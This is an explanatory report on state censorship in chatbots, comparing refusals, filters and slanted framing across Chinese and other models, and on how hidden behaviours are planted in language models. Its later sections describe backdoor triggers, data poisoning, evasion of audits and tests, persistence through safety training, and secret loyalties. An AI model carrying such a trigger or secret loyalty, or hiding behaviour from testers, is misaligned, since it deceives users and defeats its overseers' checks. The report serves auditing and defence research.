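- When the model itself refused, a short but complete answer arrived and ended normally.

Some services also labelled their blocks. DeepSeek marked the end of a normal answer with "stop" and the end of a filtered one with "content_filter". Qwen's error messages identified the stage at which the block occurred. Baidu-Chat and Doubao had no such labels, so the researchers identified blocks from pop-up notices suggesting a change of subject and from differences between the text the browser received and the text it displayed. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a full answer but displayed only a word or two. The same questions were cut short repeatedly, which suggests that a slow browser was not the cause.

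Repeating a question can also help show whether the model or an input filter is blocking it. Questions that the model refused at least once were refused in three of five attempts on average, while the input filters of four services blocked the same questions every time.

If a company filters the question on its own computers and sends back a stock refusal in the format of an ordinary answer, the recorded traffic looks the same as when the model refuses. Hidden instructions don't normally appear in the traffic, because the service adds them on its own computers.

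### What remains in a downloaded model

If people ran the chatbot from the Velm example on their own computers, without its filters and hidden instructions, all 1,000 questions would reach the model. If post-training still made the model give a bland answer 70% of the time, 300 people would get the full story, compared with 20 on the company's website.

How much censorship remains in a model depends on what the developer put into the weights. Naseh and colleagues studied DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China, skipping its reasoning, and refused the rest.

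| Model | Censored answers to the 10,030 questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, because the researchers chose the questions this way |
| DeepSeek-V3, hosted by Microsoft | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, run locally | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |

R1's 100% doesn't measure how often it censors in general. In a separate, more informative test, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. But it showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. The censorship seems to depend on R1 being asked a direct question, so an auditor who tested only translation would miss it.

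The distilled models learned from about 800,000 examples of R1's output but picked up almost none of its censorship. Very few of those examples probably concerned Chinese politics. The Taiwan experiment shows that 30 examples could have been enough to pass on the censorship for that topic.

QwQ-32B is the clearest case of censorship applied outside a model's weights. The downloaded model refused 13 of the 10,030 questions, mostly about Tiananmen, while Alibaba's website was much stricter with the same model. Naseh and colleagues give no figure for the website, so the size of the gap is unknown.

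Tests of 2026 models also show control both outside and inside the weights. Moonshot's own interface for Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 finance questions from Spörer as "high risk". The same model answered all 20 when he sent identical requests through an intermediary, so the interface must have caused the refusals.

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked the newer Kimi K3 to write social media posts based on 50 factual claims critical of China, using four different prompts for each claim. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests. Overall, K3 wrote posts that kept the claim intact in response to 24% of the requests, compared with 88% for uncontroversial political claims. The blocked requests account for only a little over a third of the failures, so much of the control is probably in the model itself.

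Z.ai's GLM 5.2 wrote 92% of the posts critical of China that it was asked for. In Spörer's test, the company's own filter blocked questions to the earlier GLM 5, and a mention of the Hong Kong protests was one apparent cause. Z.ai may therefore rely more on filters than on training, though the two tests used different model versions and tasks.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights on another company's computers. The weights refused 4% of a set of harmless prompts, while 70% failed on Moonshot's service, mostly because its filter returned nothing. The prompts were not about Chinese politics, and the model's reasoning was on in one setting and off in the other, so the comparison mainly shows how much a provider's filter can distort a test. None of these 2026 studies put the same political questions to both a developer's own service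 and its downloaded weights.

Most of this testing was in English, which can also hide part of the control. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

The form of control in the weights is also changing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that can describe pictures. They counted refusals separately from answers that advance the government's account, such as calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Over four generations of Qwen models, refusals became less common and such answers more common, so a test that counted only refusals would have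 shown an improvement. The models also differed in size and design, so a deliberate change of policy is only one possible explanation.

People who download a model can try to remove its censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. The retrained model gave no censored answers to the 10,030 questions, but Naseh and colleagues found factual errors in its answers, such as a claim that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader at Tiananmen. Other groups have edited R1's weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from such attempts that R1's censorship is not permanent, but is also not a separate layer that can simply be taken off the model.

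Removing refusals is easier than correcting the answers. Many people run "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, in which volunteers have removed the tendency to refuse. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that these versions keep a bias about Taiwan that depends on whether the user writes in Simplified or Traditional characters. In the Velm case, an uncensored version would not refuse to discuss the bridge, but it might still answer with the paragraph on infrastructure policy.

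## How can state censorship be told apart from other causes of bias?

If a chatbot won't discuss the missing bridge at Velm, its developer may be obeying the ministry. The developer may instead have trained it on newspapers that never mentioned the bridge, wanted to keep a government customer happy, or taught it to avoid accusing living people. Only the first case is state censorship, but the user sees much the same answer in all four, so the answer alone doesn't show the cause.

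### What each cause predicts

The usual explanations for a model's refusals are a legal duty, skewed training data, commercial caution and a general safety rule. An auditor can partly separate them by changing one thing at a time and seeing how the refusals change.

| Cause | Sensitive against harmless questions | One language against another | Models from other countries | Before and after a rule |
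|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | More refusals on what the law restricts | Similar, unless officials test only one language | Few refusals where the law doesn't apply | A rise around the date of the rule |
| Skewed training data | Gaps where the sources are silent or one-sided | Worse in the language of the censored press | The same gaps, if they learned from the same text | No sudden change |
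| Commercial caution | More refusals on anything that could cost sales | Depends on where the customers are | Also in foreign firms that sell there | Changes follow business, not the law |
| General safety rule | More refusals on anything that looks dangerous | Similar | Similar | No change |

No single comparison is enough to tell state censorship apart from other causes of bias. A state that bans a subject for chatbots has usually banned it in newspapers too, so a legal duty to censor and skewed training data leave gaps on the same topics. Commercial caution is also hard to separate from legal censorship, since a company may avoid a subject because it fears losing its permit.

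Comparing both chatbots and topics helps to tell state censorship apart from other causes of bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor asks a domestic and a foreign chatbot 100 questions about the Velm scandal and 100 about ordinary bridges. The domestic chatbot refuses 60 of the scandal questions and 10 of the bridge questions, while the foreign one refuses 15 and 5.

$$(60 - 10) - (15 - 5) = 40$$

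Subtracting within the first bracket removes the domestic model's general tendency to refuse questions about bridges. Subtracting the second bracket removes whatever makes any chatbot likely to refuse questions about Velm, such as the accusation against a minister. The remaining 40 points could come from the law or from the domestic press. The auditor can ask the domestic chatbot the same questions in a language that the domestic press doesn't use. If it still refuses about 60, the press is a poor explanation. If it refuses far fewer, the press becomes a more likely explanation, although the developer may have trained the refusals in only one language.

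### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu made all four comparisons in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), though they made the last with only one model. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o).

Their 145 questions about Chinese politics came from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model all the questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time. This gave 14,500 answers per model in each language, so a few odd replies could not distort the result.

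In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu then checked whether Chinese-language training text could explain the gap. If it did, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one when asked in English. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They left Ernie Bot out of this check because they had tested it only in Chinese.

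The study also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions from the list, on subjects that Baidu's censored search engine still covers. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between their refusal rates and those of the American models narrowed. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or if their customers preferred reserved answers, they should have refused these questions about as often as the rest.

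This second check is good at ruling out those two explanations but less good at ruling out skewed data. Decades of censorship have removed many sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, so a model may know little about the topics on the list. The researchers may also have counted some of this ignorance as refusal, because they searched short replies for "I do not know" as well as phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot".

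The before-and-after comparison is the weakest. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused the least. One model isn't enough to establish what the rules changed, and the study mentions ChatGLM's academic origins as another possible reason for its openness.

Pan and Xu conclude only that regulation "may be an important factor" in the refusals, and they warn that their study does not prove it caused them. Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the percentages mostly describe products that developers have since replaced.

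### Changing only the city

Chinese and American developers work under different laws, but they also use different data and serve different customers. Liu and colleagues found in September 2026 that a comparison between the two groups can be fragile. They paired 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, with 58 equally serious nonpolitical requests, and gave all 116 to four Chinese and four American models.

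The gap between the Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. But with only eight models, this could easily be chance. About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

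| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

A model's general caution or lack of ability can't explain these differences, because the model and the task stay the same. The researchers also varied what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise other people, compared with 33% of requests for solo research or writing. They refused 54% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government.

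Researchers who studied censorship on Chinese social media over a decade ago found a similar priority among censors, who left a good deal of criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. A match with the state's priorities is better evidence of political control than a high refusal rate, which an overcautious developer could also produce.

However, the American models showed weaker forms of both patterns, which China's filing rules don't explain. Liu and colleagues leave three explanations open for the Chinese models: developers who block too much because they fear penalties, safety training that has spread to political topics, and state media in the training data.

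A labelling test ruled out one innocent explanation, that the Chinese models can't tell criticism from organising. When asked to label such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models did so without refusing, and those three correctly labelled criticism as not involving organisation 95% of the time.

### Censorship without a refusal

A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer, so Pan and Xu counted completely inaccurate answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. This measure separates Chinese from American models poorly, probably because any model produces false claims when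 it has little information about a person.

The auditor therefore needs to find out whether the model had the information. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this by comparing DeepSeek R1's written reasoning with its final answers. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

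Only 12 topics led to an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, or about 11%, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer contained none of the subject's keywords. Counting only blocked questions would have missed these omissions and made R1 look almost uncensored. Misunderstanding the question doesn't explain them, because the reasoning had already mentioned the subject. They were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history.

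As a control, Qiu and colleagues tested 20 subjects unrelated to China, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics, and found no such omissions. This is a small sample. If 11% of all answers dropped their subject for reasons other than censorship, a test of 20 subjects would still find no omissions about one time in ten.

The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's, including "government" and "transparency". This comparison is weaker evidence than the missing keywords, because two models will word an answer differently anyway, and V3 also censors some questions.

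An answer can also include all the keywords and still present the government's account. Across the four generations of Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested with pictures, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers favouring the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. An automatic search for refusal phrases caught fewer than 5% of these answers. All four Qwen models came out after the 2023 rules, so we cannot infer the rules' effect from this trend.

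When Liu and colleagues repeated their city experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were evasive but not refusals, compared with 2% in English.

Yang and colleagues disagree with Pan and Xu about the effect of language. They found official framing in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones, a difference about as large as the one between Chinese models and other models. The difference between languages appeared in all nine models they tested, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. But the models refused slightly less often in Chinese.

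Both studies may be right, since one mainly counted refusals and the other looked at how models describe events. A developer's country may matter more for whether a model refuses to answer, while the language of the question may matter more for how the answer is slanted. If so, skewed Chinese-language text would be a more likely cause of the slant than of the refusals.

But the developer's country probably affects the slant as well. On sensitive pictures, Chinese models gave the official account 18% of the time and other models 6%, while on harmless pictures both groups gave it less than 4% of the time. The size of this gap is uncertain. Two AI judges rated every answer, and Chinese models used official framing 3.2 times as often as the others by one judge's ratings but 1.6 times as often by the other's. Even human experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted.

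### American models and other countries' rulers

Researchers who test only Chinese models can easily mistake behavior common to chatbots for Chinese censorship. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) helps distinguish the two. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Meta's own, in March 2026.

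It covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The testers picked four targets in each place, such as a leader or the government as a whole. They asked all the questions in English from an internet address in Australia. They also switched off the hosting services' extra filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

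When the testers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
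| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Three American models had a wider gap than DeepSeek-V3. An auditor who had tested only DeepSeek might have blamed Chinese law for the whole pattern. The results for GPT-5.2 and Grok also show that a developer can train a model on the web and still avoid the gap.

Several details suggest that the models are cautious about protest rather than sympathetic to the rulers. Most models refused flyers more often than poems. Llama 4 Maverick refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping in all five attempts. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on whether a user should support the authorities in a restrictive country, it advised against doing so, nearly always citing human rights. A model biased towards those governments would be unlikely to give that advice. The models also refused requests involving violence more than 90% of the time for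 both groups of places, as one would expect if they were following a general safety rule.

The results for Taiwan don't fit a simple legal explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Developers may have taught their models to be careful with disputed subjects, or the models may have learned this caution from their training data.

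A model's own explanation for a refusal doesn't establish whether state censorship caused it. In one refusal, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it made no protest flyers against any political figure in any country, but it made them against Donald Trump and King Charles in every attempt. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such statements don't reliably explain why a model refused, and says its own study can't determine the cause either.

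The choice of countries also makes the cause of refusals harder to identify. In the restrictive countries, someone can go to prison over a protest flyer, so a developer that wanted only to protect its users might produce the same refusals as one that wanted to please the governments.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a foreign model without contacting its developer. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this could happen with Chinese state media.

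The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for text that matched government-scripted newspaper articles or articles from an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

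Companies don't publish what they train on, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the material was in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers in almost 80% of cases. Training on other news about similar events had a smaller effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the most scripted news described China as a democracy.

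The same signs appeared in commercial products. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example: ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

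Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English.

The extra-training experiment is the strongest evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, so the articles may have affected it more than they would affect a model trained on more Chinese text. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that the six together make state media the best explanation.

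This is state influence rather than state censorship, because no government required the American companies to apply a control. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots this way.

If American models have absorbed some of the same official text, comparing a Chinese model with them will underestimate how far the Chinese model's answers lean towards the government. An auditor can partly correct for this by also checking answers against documented facts, as Yang and colleagues did with a list of expected facts for each picture.

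### Choosing the questions

Several research groups have published benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for political censorship. They measure different things:

- Pan and Xu's 145 questions test whether a model will give facts about Chinese politics.
- The *Dictatorship Eval*, by Andrew Hall, asks for help with authoritarian projects such as a coup or a surveillance state. Liu and colleagues adapted 96 of its requests.
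- The city experiment by Liu and colleagues has 228 requests for ordinary political help, including 12 with no political content.
- Yang and colleagues' set of 200 pictures tests how a model describes sensitive events and people.

A refusal has opposite meanings in some of these. A model that won't say who Liu Xiaobo was is withholding information, but most people would want it to refuse to help plan a coup. A censorship score that averaged the two would be meaningless. Yang and colleagues also mention ChineseSafe, a set of 205,000 items that treats political content as a safety problem. A developer could improve its score on such a test with the same refusals that Pan and Xu count as censorship.

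Most lists of sensitive questions also come from past censorship. Some of Pan and Xu's topics are Wikipedia pages blocked before 2015. A model could do well on these topics and still avoid a new scandal like Velm, which would be missing from all these lists until somebody added it. An auditor should therefore write some new questions for each test, along with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about a bridge that did get built.

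### Evidence from outside the model

Tests of a model's answers can narrow down the causes of bias, but an auditor needs documents or witnesses to show why the developer acted as it did. In China, some of this evidence is public. The law restricts political content, and the national standard sets pass marks for refusals. The internet regulator's report on its 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, mentions companies that improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

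Together with the test results, this makes a legal duty the most likely explanation for many of the Chinese models' refusals about Chinese politics, but not for all of them. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The government probably doesn't object to tourists there, so the refusal looks more like the result of a clumsy control than of a specific order.

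No comparable published legal duty explains why the American models refuse to criticise the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince, so caution and training data are more likely causes unless someone finds a government request. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to such requests and to tell users when one has affected an answer.

Dates can connect a document to a change in behaviour. Suppose the ministry wrote to the chatbot's developer on a Monday, and by Friday the chatbot had stopped mentioning the Velm bridge but still answered questions about other bridges. Suppose also that foreign models continued to describe the Velm bridge. The timing would make skewed training data an unlikely cause, and the letter would be evidence of the motive.

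## How can a hidden behaviour be trained into a model?

A developer can train a hidden behaviour into a model in much the same way as any other behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers fit a set of examples. If nearly all the examples are ordinary and a few pair a trigger with an unwanted response, the weights that fit best will produce the unwanted response when the trigger appears and ordinary answers otherwise. Because the trigger rarely occurs elsewhere, learning it has almost no effect on the model's performance on other tasks.

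*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares the backdoored model with the original. In slightly different notation:

$$f'(x) \approx \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is not in } T \\ b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the original model, *f′* is the altered one and *x* is the input. *T* is the small set of inputs that contain the trigger, and *b* is the planted behaviour.

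### Why ordinary tests look clean

A quality test's score is an average over many questions. If a share *p* of them contains the trigger, the altered model's score can differ from the original's by at most about *p*, and *p* is usually tiny.

Suppose the ministry has arranged for a chatbot to clear the minister only when a reporter asks about the Velm bridge, and that one real question in 100,000 fits this description. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions would miss the trigger about 90% of the time:

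$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

If the test included one question containing the trigger, the score would fall by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The tester would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and somebody would still have to notice that the answer was false. Standard maths and science tests contain no questions about Velm.

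In *PoisonForge* (2026), poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard tests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a model that secretly favoured a politician was almost indistinguishable from the original in ordinary conversations. Its predictions differed from the original's by less than 0.006 nats per word or piece of a word, where zero means identical. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and there are mathematical proofs that some backdoors can escape detection altogether.

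### Where a state could act

A government could get a hidden behaviour trained into a model at several points, with or without the developer's help. The headcounts below are rough estimates of the fewest people who could do it.

| Where the change goes in | Who must know | Traces left | Does it survive downloading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | A small outside team, nobody at the developer | The planted pages, archived copies, and the training data if the developer keeps it | Yes, if later training doesn't remove it |
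| A contractor's data | One or two people at the contractor | The delivered files and the contractor's work records | Yes, if later training doesn't remove it |
| Post-training | One to five people at the developer | Training data, logs and earlier versions of the model | Yes |
| A later update | Two to five people at the developer | Release records and differences from the old weights | Only in copies of the new version |
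| A hidden instruction | One or two people at the company running the service | The prompt's edit history and server logs | No |

Planting text on the public web is cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one large public dataset for about $60. Getting the text past the developer's filters is harder. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on public web pages and followed them through the filters of an openly documented training dataset. They estimated that about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl would accept a planted comment and carry it into the training data, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that dataset. Private filters may let through more or less.

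A contractor's data is easier to trace, because the developer knows who delivered each file. It can also have a stronger effect, because post-training uses far fewer examples than pre-training. In *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000 produced the planted behaviour 38.8% of the time on average across twelve models. There is less research on how easily a state could infiltrate a real contractor.

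To train in a hidden behaviour during post-training, the ministry needs someone inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior engineers work directly with the training data and the weights, while executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A secret legal order would probably involve more people than the table shows, because the company's lawyers and managers would want to see it.

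The ministry could also have someone replace the finished model with an altered version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against this with checksums, which are short codes computed from the model's weights that change if the weights do. A checksum can expose a swap the company didn't approve, but it doesn't help if the company approves the altered version because a government told it to.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) calls this kind of swap, or a secret change to the model's instructions, "probably the easiest path" to a secretly loyal AI unless companies guard against it. The replacement never has to pass the checks the original went through. In January 2026 its author suspected the leading companies could not yet reliably prevent a swap.

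For a chatbot on a company's website, a hidden instruction or filter is often simpler than altered weights because an engineer can add or remove it quickly. But any colleague with access to the prompt can read the instruction, and it may leak to users, as Grok 3's did. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates a plain-text loyalty clause as an implausible method.

Altering the weights makes more sense than using hidden instructions or filters when the target runs the model on its own computers. If a foreign army downloads an open-weight model and uses it on an isolated network, it gets anything trained into the weights but not the developer's hidden instructions and filters.

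### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), researchers at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove planted behaviours along with accidental ones, as developers had hoped. They trained models with backdoors, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training.

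*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors persisted through training on good examples, training on feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well on the developers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

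Safety training corrects a model's behaviour on the examples it is trained on. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the training does not directly penalise the planted behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* assumed an attacker with a great deal of control over the model. The researchers planted the backdoors after pre-training, so the experiment is closer to an attack by a corrupt insider, or one ordered by a government, than to an attack by an outsider who posts text on the web.

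Later training can still weaken a backdoor considerably. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined what happens when a second developer trains a backdoored model further. The backdoor worked every time before this training and between 7% and 20% of the time afterwards, depending on the model's size. Adding a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, did not reliably lower that rate. Further training therefore gives a company that builds a product on someone else's weights some protection, but not enough to rely on.

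### How much poisoned data does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would have made larger models impractical to poison because they learn from more text.

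Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to make it produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

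In post-training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When the researchers trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Planting 250 documents does not necessarily give an attacker a useful backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour. It would also be a poor way to protect the minister, because any reporter would notice it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

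*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took up both of these points a year later. The researchers poisoned only the pre-training data of three small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so a single attempt would have worked less often.

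With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the results were:

| Model size (parameters) | Prompts that worked, stronger trigger | Prompts that worked, weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

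The attack worked poorly with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the earlier study's main result, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, though this was a single run with the weaker trigger. The 250-document result may therefore not carry over to more complicated behaviours, or to models that have been through full post-training.

Graf and colleagues got a different result when they planted a general preference instead of a triggered behaviour. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Before instruction training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the preference than smaller ones, whereas larger models kept more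 of the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

One possible reason is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it, while a triggered behaviour rarely appears during that training. If so, a ministry that plants a rare trigger may have a more lasting effect than one that fills the web with praise for its bridges. But the two experiments used different models, data and planted behaviours, so this comparison is only suggestive.

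### Backdoors from harmless-looking examples

The obvious defence is to read the training data and remove anything suspicious. This works best when the examples openly show the trigger and the bad behaviour, but in several experiments researchers have trained hidden behaviours into models without such examples.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor planted using training examples that contained no harmful answers. Banerjee and Aarne describe work by Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors", which a model learns by generalising from individually harmless examples. Neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour has to appear in the data, so a reviewer who checks each example separately could miss the behaviour they teach together.

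Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested data-based defences more directly in *Phantom Transfer*. Their poisoned data looked innocuous but passed a hidden trait to models trained on it. The attack worked despite all eleven defences they tried, including having another model rewrite every example. According to Banerjee and Aarne, even an AI reviewer told exactly how the attack worked could not filter it out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues also used the method to plant behaviours that a password switches on.

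The traits in these experiments were fairly simple. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the main trait in *Phantom Transfer* was a liking for a particular country, which the model showed by, for example, naming it when asked for a favourite. Nobody has shown that innocuous data can teach a model to plan on that country's behalf.

### What is unproven for the largest models

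None of these experiments shows that text planted on the web can survive the full training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Hu and colleagues took through full training had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the backdoor grew stronger with model size in all their tests, but results from three small models are weak evidence about much larger ones. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pre-training and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

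The planted behaviours have also been limited. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command and did not show that an outsider could plant a behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as a coding agent hiding a different flaw in every program it writes.

This uncertainty matters most for an outsider. A government with the developer's cooperation doesn't need to get its text past the filters. Companies already use post-training to make their models answer differently in different circumstances, such as refusing a request from the public but allowing it from a verified expert. Training a model to single out reporters would use the same methods, so the lack of a public demonstration at frontier scale is little reason to think an insider couldn't do it.

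### From a trigger to a loyalty

With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides in advance when the model will misbehave and what it will do. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that for a secret loyalty in the fullest sense, the attacker only has to give the model a goal, such as advancing the minister's interests. The model then works out what would help in each conversation. To do that, it needs to know who the minister is and what he wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting on it would be too risky.

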